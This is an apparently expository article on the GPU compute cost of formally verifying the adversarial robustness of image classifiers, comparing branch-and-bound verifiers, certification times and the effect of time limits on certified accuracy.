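BaBSB splits the range of one input at a time, which suits a network with five inputs. On MNIST images, which have 784 inputs, it did much worse than a MILP solver even on easy properties. For these images, Bunel and colleagues instead used BaBSR, which splits ReLUs and solves one LP for each subproblem. The LPs soon became the bottleneck. Each took 0.17 seconds on a network with 1,226 ReLUs, so about 21,000 could be solved in an hour. On a network with 4,804 ReLUs, each took more than two seconds, which reduced the number per hour to fewer than 1,800.

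### Moving the bounds to a GPU

LP solvers are hard to speed up with a GPU because they run many steps in sequence, each depending on the last. They also often treat a convolution as a general matrix, which wastes its regular structure. Bound propagation uses the same operations as running or training a network, and GPU software is already highly optimised for those operations.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, measured the effect of the move to GPUs on the OVAL benchmark, which has 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks (Base, Wide and Deep). Each property concerns a single wrong class, as in the β-CROWN experiments. The perturbation radius comes from a search for a value that makes the problem moderately hard for BaBSR, so few cases are trivial or hopeless. Average times on OVAL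 therefore don't indicate the average time on an ordinary test set, where most images are easy.

The table gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts, with a limit of one hour.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP with Gurobi | 2,582 s; 13,929; 57% | 1,703 s; 4,171; 38% | 1,831 s; 6,268; 25% |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s; 7,014; 25% | 1,237 s; 2,737; 17% | 783 s; 848; 7% |
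| BaBSR with GPU bounds | 809 s; 166,478; 20% | 499 s; 80,704; 10% | 207 s; 18,140; 3% |
| BaDNB | 309 s; 38,497; 7% | 166 s; 11,259; 4% | 10.5 s; 368; 0% |

Gurobi ran on six cores of an i7-6850K processor. The other two verifiers ran on one Titan Xp GPU, which also computed the ranges of the hidden ReLUs for the Gurobi versions. The MILP approach could probably do better than its row shows, because De Palma and colleagues saved time by giving the solver ranges from fast, fairly loose methods, without the LP tightening that Tjeng and colleagues had used.

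The two BaBSR rows show most directly what the GPU contributed, since the rule for choosing splits is the same and only the method of bounding subproblems differs. On Base, the GPU version bounded about 206 subproblems a second and Gurobi about five. On Deep the rates were 88 and one. Yet the total time fell only by a factor of 1.7 on Base and 3.8 on Deep. The GPU method stops before it reaches the best bound that the LP allows, so it needs more splits. (Timeouts exaggerate the increase in subproblems, because a faster verifier gets through more of them in the hour before it gives up.)

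Computing bounds faster could even lead to more timeouts if that was the only change. De Palma and colleagues also tried BaBSR on the same GPU with bounds that need only a single pass through the network. On Base, this version averaged 2,418 seconds and timed out on 66% of properties, compared with 25% for Gurobi on the CPU.

BaDNB, the complete system, adds a better branching rule (FSB), computes the ranges of hidden ReLUs only once, and adjusts how much computation it uses for each bound. On Deep, these changes cut the average time from 207 to 10.5 seconds, a much larger gain than replacing Gurobi gave. The two kinds of gain are hard to separate completely, though, because FSB depends on bounds that need little computation and that a GPU can compute for many candidate splits at once.

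De Palma and colleagues also tested two larger networks in a way closer to certifying a test set. They took the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, removed those the network misclassified, and tried to prove the rest robust against every wrong class. On a network with 16,643 ReLUs at ε = 2/255, MILP averaged 1,353 seconds with 26% timeouts, and BaDNB averaged 211 seconds with 5%. On a network with 49,411 ReLUs at ε = 8/255, MILP averaged 1,611 seconds with 38% timeouts, and BaDNB averaged 667 seconds with 14%.

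### Comparing CPU time with GPU time

Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with others on the larger set of properties from which OVAL is drawn. Each method had one CPU and one GPU, again with a one-hour limit. On Deep, BaBSR with an LP solver averaged 2,855 seconds and timed out on 54% of properties. An earlier version of De Palma and colleagues' GPU method averaged 230 seconds and timed out on 4.4%. Xu and colleagues' verifier was faster still and timed out on 1.6%.

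The GPU method of De Palma and colleagues takes about the same time in both papers (207 and 230 seconds), but the LP-based baseline takes 783 seconds in the first and 2,855 in the second. The GPU method is therefore less than four times as fast as the baseline in the first paper and more than twelve times as fast in the second. The baseline times probably differ because De Palma and colleagues let Gurobi bound several subproblems in parallel on six cores, though the properties also differ somewhat and may explain part of the gap.

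Core hours cannot be converted to GPU hours at a fixed rate, so counting core hours instead of elapsed time does not solve the problem. We can calculate the rate for one pair of processors from the OVAL results. On Base, BaBSR with Gurobi used 2.25 core hours per property and the GPU version used 0.22 GPU hours, so one GPU hour replaced ten core hours. On Deep, it replaced 23. With BaDNB as the GPU verifier, the rate on Deep is almost 450. The rate depends on the network, on how well the search fills the GPU's batches and above all on the algorithm, so a rate from one experiment cannot be used to convert the CPU hours of another. These rates are also rough, because the Gurobi runs used the GPU for some of their work.

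An equal-cost comparison avoids the conversion by giving each verifier the same budget. In VNN-COMP, for example, teams choose among cloud machines with similar rental prices, such as one with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, or one with 32 virtual CPUs and an A10G GPU. This shows how much a user can verify for a given sum, but the result depends on current prices and on how well each team has written its software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came first and second on the GPU machine, and PyRAT came third on the CPU-only machine.

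### Where solvers still help

MILP solvers remain competitive when a network is small enough to solve each LP quickly. In tests by Bunel and colleagues, a MILP solver beat all the branch-and-bound methods on small artificial networks whose neurons were highly correlated. It also did slightly better than BaBSR on the hardest properties of the MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs, but BaBSR was clearly ahead on the network with 4,804.

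α,β-CROWN still includes a MILP mode for smaller networks. It first runs α-CROWN on the GPU to get tight values of l and u, then passes the encoded problem to a MILP solver. The GPU thus takes over the computation of bounds, which used up nearly all of the time on the small MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues.

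## How many GPU hours does it take to certify a whole test set?

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed between 31 and 83 hours on one GPU to certify a single CNN7 network on all 10,000 test images. The fastest network to certify in their benchmark, trained for MNIST at ε = 0.1, took half an hour. Both cases used the same verifier and time limit, so most of the difference must come from how many images took a long time to verify.

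### Adding up the run times

Let rᵢ be the time a verifier would need to reach a verdict on image i without a limit, whether the verdict is a proof or a counterexample, with rᵢ = ∞ if it would never finish. Under a limit of T, the run stops at rᵢ or at T, whichever comes first. Misclassified images need no run, so the total for the test set is

C(T) = the sum of min(rᵢ, T) over all correctly classified images.

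Dividing the total seconds by 3,600 gives GPU hours, if each GPU works on one image at a time. The images are independent, so eight GPUs can share a test set and finish in about an eighth of the time, but the number of GPU hours stays the same.

Grouping the images by how their runs end splits the total into

C(T) = F + S(T) + U(T) × T,

where F is the time spent on images that the attack and the fast bounds settle, S(T) is the time spent on images that branch-and-bound settles within the limit, and U(T) is the number of images still unresolved at T.

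Suppose that a network classifies 8,000 of 10,000 images correctly. The fast stages settle 5,000 of them in 0.1 seconds each, branch-and-bound settles 2,700 in an average of five seconds, and 300 time out after 1,000 seconds. The total is

500 + 13,500 + 300,000 = 314,000 seconds,

or 87 hours. The 300 timeouts are 3% of the test set and take more than 95% of the time.

A faster GPU reduces the total GPU time only a little. Doubling the speed of every stage would save about two hours on the images that get a verdict, but an image that still times out takes 1,000 seconds on any GPU. For images that would otherwise time out, extra speed helps only if it lets the search finish within the limit, and then the main gain may be higher certified accuracy.

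Raising the time limit by one second adds up to one second of GPU time for each unresolved image, so C(T) grows at a rate of U(T). In the example, raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 seconds would take up to 83 more GPU hours, and less if some of the 300 unresolved searches finished before the new limit.

### Published totals

The table gives all the times from Mao and colleagues' benchmark, converted to hours. Each cell shows the training time, then the certification time. MN-BaB ran only on the images that the faster bounds had not certified, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and PGD is the standard form of adversarial training.

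| Training method | MNIST, 0.1 (RTX 2080 Ti) | MNIST, 0.3 (RTX 2080 Ti) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (L4) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (RTX 2080 Ti) | TinyImageNet, 1/255 (L4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.2 / – | 3.1 / – | 7.8 / – | 18 / – | 28 / – |
| EDAC | 8.6 / – | 6.1 / – | 36 / – | 36 / – | 56 / – |
| IBP | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 8.9 | 3.3 / 36 | 3.1 / 5.3 | 19 / 1.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.6 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 7.2 | 7.5 / 53 | 5.8 / 5.6 | 56 / 3.6 |
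| SABR | 5.0 / 1.7 | 2.7 / 14 | 6.7 / 44 | 11 / 18 | 31 / 5.0 |
| TAPS | 11 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 13 | 31 / 31 | 9.2 / 11 | 78 / 4.2 |
| STAPS | 6.9 / 1.9 | 3.9 / 14 | 13 / 83 | 28 / 12 | 92 / 7.2 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.9 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 12 | 10 / 75 | 6.1 / 16 | 42 / 1.4 |

The PGD and EDAC networks have no certification time because Mao and colleagues tried to certify only ten images on each. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD network withstood the attacks on 7,241 images. If the verifier had spent 1,000 seconds on each, it would have taken about 2,000 hours, or 84 days on one GPU, and the certified accuracy would most likely have been near zero.

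Certification does not always take longer at a larger radius. On MNIST, going from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the time by a factor of 6 to 14. On CIFAR-10, all six methods take less time at 8/255 than at 2/255, although the change of GPU makes the comparison less exact. Networks trained for 8/255 classify only about half of the images correctly, so fewer images need a proof, and between 18 and 77 remain unresolved, compared with up to 328 at 2/255. TinyImageNet takes little time to certify for a similar reason, since no certified network there has a natural accuracy above 36%.

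Two earlier papers also report MN-BaB times for CNN7. *Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example. *TAPS* (2023) introduced two methods. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and adversarial attacks for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, give times for a different task, certifying networks against an attacker who adds the same change to every image. They train the networks with CITRUS, a method meant to make networks robust to such changes. They then certify them on sets of five images, proving a lower bound on accuracy when the same change is added to all five.

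| Source and training method | Verifier and limit | GPU | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Training*, SABR | MN-BaB, same configuration as in the next two rows | Titan RTX | about 34 h | about 28 h | about 2 h |
| *TAPS*, TAPS | MN-BaB, 1,000 s | Titan RTX | 4.8 h at 0.1; 12 h at 0.3 | 46 h at 2/255; 7.5 h at 8/255 | 6.5 h |
| *TAPS*, STAPS | MN-BaB, 1,000 s | Titan RTX | 3.6 h at 0.1; 35 h at 0.3 | 111 h at 2/255; 22 h at 8/255 | 9.8 h |
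| Xu and Singh, CITRUS | incomplete, sets of five images | RTX 3090 | about 8 h | about 11 h | about 18 h |

The CITRUS row is not comparable with the others because CITRUS certifies a weaker property, in which the attacker must use one change for five images and can't tailor it to each. The verifier is also incomplete, so the certified figures are lower bounds that more time might not improve. CITRUS takes eleven hours for the 2,000 sets of five images in the CIFAR-10 test set, or about 20 seconds per set. TinyImageNet takes the longest of the three test sets with CITRUS, but is one of the quickest with MN-BaB.

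### What 328 unresolved images should cost

The MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has an adversarial accuracy of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. The 3.28-point gap is the 328 of 10,000 images on which the attacks failed but the verifier did not prove robustness. At 1,000 seconds each, these images would take 328,000 seconds, or about 91 hours.

But the measured total for this network, including all the other images, is only 2.7 × 10⁵ seconds, or 75 hours. That is enough for at most about 270 full timeouts of 1,000 seconds each. If the total and the accuracies come from the same run and the verifier handled one image at a time, at least about 58 of the 328 images must have used less than their full 1,000 seconds.

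The same calculation gives too high a result for some of the other CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 and too low a result for others. The second column below counts the correctly classified images that neither IBP nor CROWN-IBP certified, which is the most that could have needed MN-BaB.

| Training method | Images left for MN-BaB | Unresolved | Unresolved × 1,000 s | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
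| IBP | 1,292 | 11 | 3 h | 36 h |
| CROWN-IBP | 1,274 | 17 | 5 h | 53 h |
| SABR | 3,307 | 195 | 54 h | 44 h |
| TAPS | 2,430 | 135 | 38 h | 31 h |
| STAPS | 4,613 | 188 | 52 h | 83 h |
| MTL-IBP | 5,551 | 328 | 91 h | 75 h |

For the IBP network, timeouts account for at most three of the 36 hours. To fill the rest, the other 1,281 images would have to average 93 seconds each, and 1,139 of those are fragile. The quick attack at the start probably missed many of the counterexamples, and MN-BaB found them only after a long search. Or the total may include the separate attacks that Mao and colleagues ran to measure adversarial accuracy.

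The estimate is too high for SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, and this happens on more than one test set. At 1,000 seconds each, the unresolved images alone would take longer than the measured total for 20 of the benchmark's 30 certified networks. The most extreme case is MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, with 76 unresolved images and a total of 5,100 seconds, which leaves at most 67 seconds per unresolved image.

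Mao and colleagues give one total per network without breaking it down, so we can only guess the cause of the gaps. MN-BaB may have stopped early on some images, for example because it ran out of memory. They may also have verified several images at once. Or, since they trained each network with three random seeds, they may have timed a different run from the one that produced the accuracies. Rounding can't be the cause, because the totals have two significant digits and the gaps are often much larger than the rounding error.

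Some verifiers are designed to stop early on images that are likely to time out. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, used a branch-and-bound verifier based on the OVAL framework, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. Except on MNIST, the verifier could stop well before the limit if it predicted a likely timeout. With such a rule, U(T) × T is only an upper bound on the time spent on unresolved images. The rule can also lower the certified accuracy slightly by stopping a proof that would have finished in time.

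The simple estimate does hold in *TAPS*. For the five networks trained with TAPS, unresolved images, at 1,000 seconds each, would account for 51% to 94% of the measured certification time. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 144 unresolved images would take 40 of the 46 hours.

The estimate is therefore useful for rough planning, but it can't replace a measured total. A short table showing how many images each stage settled and how long each stage took would remove the need to estimate, and the people who run the verifier could provide it with almost no extra work.

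### Certification time and training time

In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, certification took longer than training for 16 of the 30 networks. The ratio depends heavily on the test set:

| Training method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.2 | 12 | 11 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
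| SABR | 0.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| TAPS | 0.2 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| STAPS | 0.3 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |

The ratio of certification time to training time is hard to interpret without the times themselves, because two networks can have the same ratio for opposite reasons. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP has the highest ratio because it trains in just over three hours, even though its certification time is the second lowest of the six. TAPS has a ratio of one there, partly because its training takes 31 hours.

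Training time depends on what each method computes for a batch of images. If an ordinary training step takes time τ, an IBP step takes about 2τ because it computes both lower and upper bounds. SABR and MTL-IBP also run an attack of M steps, which brings the time to about (M + 2)τ. TAPS runs a separate attack for every class through the last part of the network, so its training time grows with the number of classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, training took 78 hours with TAPS and 92 hours with STAPS.

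Certification time depends on how heavily training relies on interval bounds. *TAPS* compares seven CNN7 networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all trained with the same method, that differ in how many of the six ReLU layers are in the part that training handles with attacks. With no ReLU layers in that part, 18 images remain unresolved, which adds up to five hours at 1,000 seconds each. With all six, 162 images remain, or 45 hours, but natural accuracy rises from 67.27% to 75.40% and certified accuracy from 56.14% to 61.11%. Training also takes longer when attacks cover more of the network. On TinyImageNet, extending that part from one ReLU layer to two raised the training time of TAPS from 85 to 262 hours and the certification time from 6.5 to 9 hours.

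### Certifying many networks

Most studies certify more than one network. The 30 certified networks in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues took about 490 hours to train and about 490 hours to certify, on two types of GPU. The six for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took two thirds of the certification time. Repeating everything with three random seeds, which they used to measure variation between runs, would bring certification to nearly 1,500 hours, or two months on one GPU, if each repeat took as long.

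Tuning multiplies the GPU time. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues list seven values for weight regularisation strength, four for the weight of the robust loss, three for the training radius and three for the weight of the IBP loss, for a total of 252 combinations. Training all of them at ten hours each would take 105 days on one L4, and certifying them at 75 hours each would take more than two years. Mao and colleagues used judgement to narrow the search. Kaulen and colleagues put the number of evaluations in the benchmark's grid searches at up to 250.

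Researchers therefore use faster methods to choose between candidate networks and run the complete verifier only on the finalists. Kaulen and colleagues, who call complete verification of every configuration computationally infeasible, use an incomplete verifier during the search. *TAPS* selects networks by their accuracy on the adversarial examples used in its training loss. Across the networks in that paper, this accuracy correlates with certified accuracy at 0.997 on CIFAR-10 and 0.914 on MNIST.

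A search that compares networks by fast bounds alone can also discard the better one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP network of Mao and colleagues is 31 points ahead of the MTL-IBP network on fast bounds, but eight points behind once MN-BaB has run. The risk is probably smaller when all the candidates come from the same training method, but searches vary the weight of the IBP loss, which affects how well fast bounds work.

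Long GPU times also limit how often researchers repeat an experiment. *TAPS* reports repeated runs only for the best method in each of four settings, because some experiments took up to ten GPU days. In the longest, a STAPS network for TinyImageNet, training took almost all of that time and certification took less than ten hours. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, training took 13 hours and certification took 111. For smaller comparisons between variants of a method, researchers often certify only part of the test set, as *Certified Training* did with the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

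## How much does certified accuracy change when the time limit changes?

Branch-and-bound adds most of its certified accuracy early in the search. At a small perturbation radius, adding branch-and-bound to the fast bounds can raise certified accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Raising the time limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds per image probably adds a few points at most, although it can multiply the GPU time by six or seven.

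### The gain from having any search

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* certified its networks once with fast bounds alone, taking the better of IBP and CROWN, and once with branch-and-bound. The table gives the results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. The fast-bound figures are those listed by Kaulen and colleagues.

| ε | Fast bounds only | With branch-and-bound | Gain |
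|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 51.35% | 63.24% | 11.89 points |
| 8/255 | 34.64% | 35.44% | 0.80 points |

The paper's appendix applies the faster methods to the same networks as its main results, so each row describes a single network and the gain comes entirely from the verifier. The search certified 1,189 more test images at 2/255 but only 80 more at 8/255. CROWN also barely helped at 8/255, where IBP alone certified 34.61%, three images fewer than the two methods together.

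The size of the gain depends on which fast bounds the comparison starts from. For the MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained for 2/255, MN-BaB adds 63.8 points to interval bounds and 41.1 points to CROWN-IBP. Full CROWN computes tighter ranges for the hidden ReLUs than CROWN-IBP does, so it leaves less for the search to add. (The two MTL-IBP networks also differ in their training, so this comparison is rough.)

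For the network trained with IBP, MN-BaB certifies only 1.8 points more than interval bounds. Mao and colleagues relate the difference from the MTL-IBP network to their two estimates of unstable ReLUs, which are much closer together for the IBP network, so a more precise verifier has less to correct.

Comparing two verifiers on one network can also overstate what a researcher gains from the search, since someone with only fast bounds would choose a different network. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 under fast bounds is the one trained with CROWN-IBP, at 54.86%. Under MN-BaB, it is the MTL-IBP network, at 64.41%. A complete verifier therefore raises the best certified accuracy by about 9.6 points. The MTL-IBP network also has higher natural accuracy, 78.82% compared with 67.60%.

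### Why small radii gain more

A larger radius requires more splits. In the first layer of a network, the width of a ReLU's input range is proportional to ε, so the range is four times as wide at 8/255 as at 2/255. Wider ranges include zero more often, which makes more ReLUs unstable. Each unstable ReLU also introduces more error, because CROWN's upper line lies further from the true output when the range is wider, and later layers can magnify that error.

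Training compensates for this. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss,

where α is a fixed weight, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* uses α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. A small α preserves natural accuracy but produces a network that fast bounds can rarely certify. That works at 2/255 because branch-and-bound can supply many of the missing proofs. At 8/255 it is less effective, so the training itself has to make the network easy to verify, and little remains for the search to add.

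Kaulen and colleagues found the same pattern with an automated search that could choose any α from 0.001 to 0.5. The best networks they list use an α of 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255 and 0.216 to 0.5 at 8/255.

The gain at 8/255 is thus small partly because of which networks researchers choose to report. A network trained at 8/255 with α = 0.004 would leave many more images to branch-and-bound, but most of them would probably time out. The compute needed for verification can also limit which networks researchers test. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* attempted branch-and-bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05, and speculates that smaller values might have given better results.

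Kaulen and colleagues also retrained networks with settings from earlier papers and measured each network's certified accuracy under CROWN and its adversarial accuracy. A search can raise certified accuracy by at most the difference between the two.

| Training method | CROWN, 2/255 | Adversarial, 2/255 | Gap | CROWN, 8/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73 |
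| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.30 |
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30 |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85 | 33.13% | 35.68% | 2.55 |

The gap shrinks at the larger radius for all four methods, most sharply for MTL-IBP and SABR, the two that rely on a complete verifier. Some of each gap is probably made up of non-robust images that the attack missed. Mao and colleagues added a branch-and-bound attack to the standard one and report an adversarial accuracy of 36.02% for their own MTL-IBP network at 8/255, two points lower than the figure in this table.

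### Cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100

The main study of Kaulen and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on the time limit. They argue that researchers should compare training methods by their whole range of trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. For each method they look for the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one accuracy without being worse on the other.

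To find the front, Kaulen and colleagues ran three automated searches of 100 training runs each for every method and benchmark, using fast bounds to assess certified accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the best networks, skipping near-duplicates. Each verification used one H100 GPU and 14 CPU cores, with the verifier in its standard configuration and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

A shorter time limit of 100 seconds was enough to recover nearly the same fronts on CIFAR-10, while Tiny ImageNet needed 250 seconds. The table gives the total GPU time for the networks tested and the reduction factor calculated from those totals.

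| Test set and ε | Training method | Networks | Hours at 1,000 s | Hours at the shorter limit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 10 | 1,311 | 208 (100 s) | 6.3 times |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 11 | 1,585 | 227 (100 s) | 7.0 times |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 2 | 208 | 119 (250 s) | 1.7 times |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 7 | 888 | 445 (250 s) | 2.0 times |

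Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving on CIFAR-10 as more than an order of magnitude, but the two examples they give are reductions by factors of six and seven. If every run keeps to its limit, shortening the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds can't reduce the total time by more than a factor of ten. An image that needs less than 100 seconds takes the same time under both limits, and one that times out under both takes exactly a tenth as long under the shorter one. For images solved between 100 and 1,000 seconds, the time falls by less than nine tenths. The total reduction therefore approaches a factor of ten only if almost all the time goes to runs that reach 1,000 seconds.

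The shorter limit still saves a lot of time. Certifying an MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 took an average of 131 hours at the long limit and 21 at the short one. On Tiny ImageNet, the shorter limit is a quarter of the original, so the total time could have fallen by at most a factor of four.

Tiny ImageNet may need more time per image because the GPU could process only 16 subproblems at once, compared with 1,024 on CIFAR-10. The verifier also must rule out up to 199 wrong classes for each image, instead of nine.

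### The same ranking at different accuracies

A shorter time limit can lower every network's certified accuracy without changing their ranking. Suppose network A reaches 62% at 100 seconds and 64% at 1,000 seconds, while network B reaches 60% and 61%. A is ahead at both limits, so anyone who only wants to choose between them can use the 100-second limit. But a paper that reports 62% for A gives a figure two points lower than the longer run would certify.

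Kaulen and colleagues found that raising the time limit increases certified accuracy and shifts their fronts, but usually changes the fronts' shape little. They therefore recommend short limits for finding good networks and long limits for the final results in a paper. They also ask the field to develop networks that take little compute to verify, instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images.

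A network drops off the front only when one with at least the same natural accuracy catches up with it in certified accuracy. Some of the margins are very small. Two of the MTL-IBP networks on the front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 have these results at 1,000 seconds:

| Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| middle of the front | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| highest certified accuracy | 79.10% | 64.61% |

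If changing the limit gained the first network seven more certified images than the second, the second would drop off the front. This may be why the appendix describes 100 seconds as recovering "most" of the networks on the front, while the main text describes the fronts as preserved. A seven-image difference means little in any case, since retraining with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to half a percentage point.

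Removing the search changes the ranking of networks much more than shortening it does. Kaulen and colleagues compared how CROWN, which does no search, and α,β-CROWN ranked the networks on each front. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. At 8/255 the correlations were between 0.84 and 1. At 2/255 they were 0.85 for CROWN-IBP, 0.74 for IBP, 0.67 for SABR and 0.33 for MTL-IBP. With only ten MTL-IBP networks, 0.33 could easily be due to chance. Fast bounds therefore ranked the networks that depend most on the search poorly, but 100 seconds of branch-and-bound was usually enough.

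This may not hold for other networks, for two reasons. Kaulen and colleagues selected every network on the fronts partly for its accuracy under fast bounds, which may have excluded networks that need long searches. They also compared the limits on only one architecture, CNN7. Discussing a separate experiment with a 300-second limit, they warn that a short limit may favour smaller networks and that wider ones might gain more from a longer limit.

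### What one more second buys

Let F(t) be the share of the N test images that need no more computing after t seconds. Misclassified images count from the start. At a limit of T, N(1 − F(T)) images are still unresolved, so one more second costs up to

N(1 − F(T)) GPU seconds and settles about N·F′(T) images,

where F′(T) is the rate at which F is rising. The return is the ratio of the two:

F′(T) ÷ (1 − F(T)) images per GPU second.

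Statisticians call this ratio the hazard rate. It is the chance that a run that has already lasted T seconds will finish in the next second. The size of the test set cancels out of the ratio.

For example, suppose that 500 images are still open at 100 seconds and that one of them finishes for each second added to the time limit. The verifier then finishes 1/500 of an image per extra GPU second, or about seven images per GPU hour. If 350 images are still open at 1,000 seconds and one finishes for every ten seconds added, the rate falls to about one image per GPU hour. Certified accuracy rises more slowly than these rates suggest, because some of the images that finish turn out to have counterexamples.

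On a real test set, F rises in steps, so we have to measure the return over an interval. For the ten MTL-IBP networks of Kaulen and colleagues, raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds took about 1,103 extra GPU hours. Spread over 900 seconds, that is

1,103 × 3,600 ÷ 900 ≈ 4,400 runs still open on average,

or about 440 per network. The same calculation for the 11 SABR networks gives 5,430 open runs, or 494 per network. On Tiny ImageNet, between 250 and 1,000 seconds, it gives 214 per network for MTL-IBP and 304 for SABR.

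These averages also limit how many runs can be open at each end of the interval. The number of open runs never rises, so at least 4,400 were open at 100 seconds and at most 4,400 at 1,000. Each run open at 100 seconds had already used 100 seconds of the 208-hour total, so at most 7,480 were open then. The ten networks were tested on 100,000 images, counting each test image once per network, so between 92.5% and 95.6% of the images were settled within 100 seconds. This includes the misclassified images, which need no run.

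The totals don't show how many images were settled in the next 900 seconds, which could be none or several thousand. If the longer limit had raised each network's certified accuracy by one percentage point, it would have certified 1,000 more images, using 1.1 GPU hours for each. If the gain had been a tenth of a point, each additional image would have taken 11 GPU hours.

### How much a still longer limit could add

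The total time measured at one time limit gives an upper bound on how much a longer limit could raise certified accuracy. Every unresolved image has used the full limit of T seconds, so the share of unresolved images cannot exceed the mean time per test image divided by T. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues report mean times of 9 to 16 seconds, depending on the training method. With their limit of 1,000 seconds, at most 0.9% to 1.6% of images can be unresolved on average, so a longer limit could raise mean certified accuracy by at most 0.9 to 1.6 points. At 2/255, the largest possible gain is 0.7 points for IBP, 2.7 for CROWN-IBP, 4.7 for MTL-IBP and 5.2 for SABR. Using both totals for MTL-IBP lowers its bound to 4.4 points. These bounds do not hold if a verifier stops work on an image before the limit without resolving it, as some do.

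Adversarial accuracy is another upper bound on certified accuracy, and it does not depend on running times. The table shows the smallest and largest gaps between the two among the six certified training methods of Mao and colleagues, who used a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Test set and ε | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 points | 0.07 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.39 points | 0.78 points |
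| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.11 points | 3.28 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 points | 0.77 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.02 points | 0.76 points |

Outside CIFAR-10 at 2/255, unlimited time would add less than one point to the certified accuracy of any of these networks. Retraining with a different random seed can change certified accuracy more than extra time can. For the IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, more time could add at most 0.11 points, while the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.68 points. For the MTL-IBP network in the same setting, more time could add up to 3.28 points, much more than the standard deviation of 0.37, so the time limit can noticeably affect its reported accuracy.

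### The shape of the curve

A results table usually gives certified accuracy at only one time limit. As the limit increases, certified accuracy rises steeply at first and then stays almost flat. β-CROWN settled more than 90 of Wang and colleagues' 100 test cases within ten seconds, and extending the limit to an hour added no more than six.

In the tail, the share of images settled may rise linearly with the logarithm of the time limit. A hard branch-and-bound search roughly doubles in size with each level of splitting, so a proof that needs ten more levels takes about 1,000 times as long. If the number of levels needed is spread evenly across images, each tenfold increase in the limit settles the same number of additional images.

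Another plausible shape is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in the time limit lets the verifier settle the same fraction of the remaining images. The fraction settled per extra second is then inversely proportional to the limit, so doubling the limit halves it.

Both assumed curves can exactly match the two MTL-IBP totals from Kaulen and colleagues. The table gives the values calculated from each curve for an average network. Settled images include both those with a proof and those with a counterexample.

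| | Logarithmic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Images open at 100 s | 628 | 598 |
| Images open at 1,000 s | 352 | 378 |
| Settled between 100 and 1,000 s | 276 | 221 |
| Settled per extra GPU hour | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Images open at 10,000 s | 77 | 239 |
| Settled between 1,000 and 10,000 s | 276 | 139 |
| Settled per extra GPU hour | 0.7 | 0.2 |

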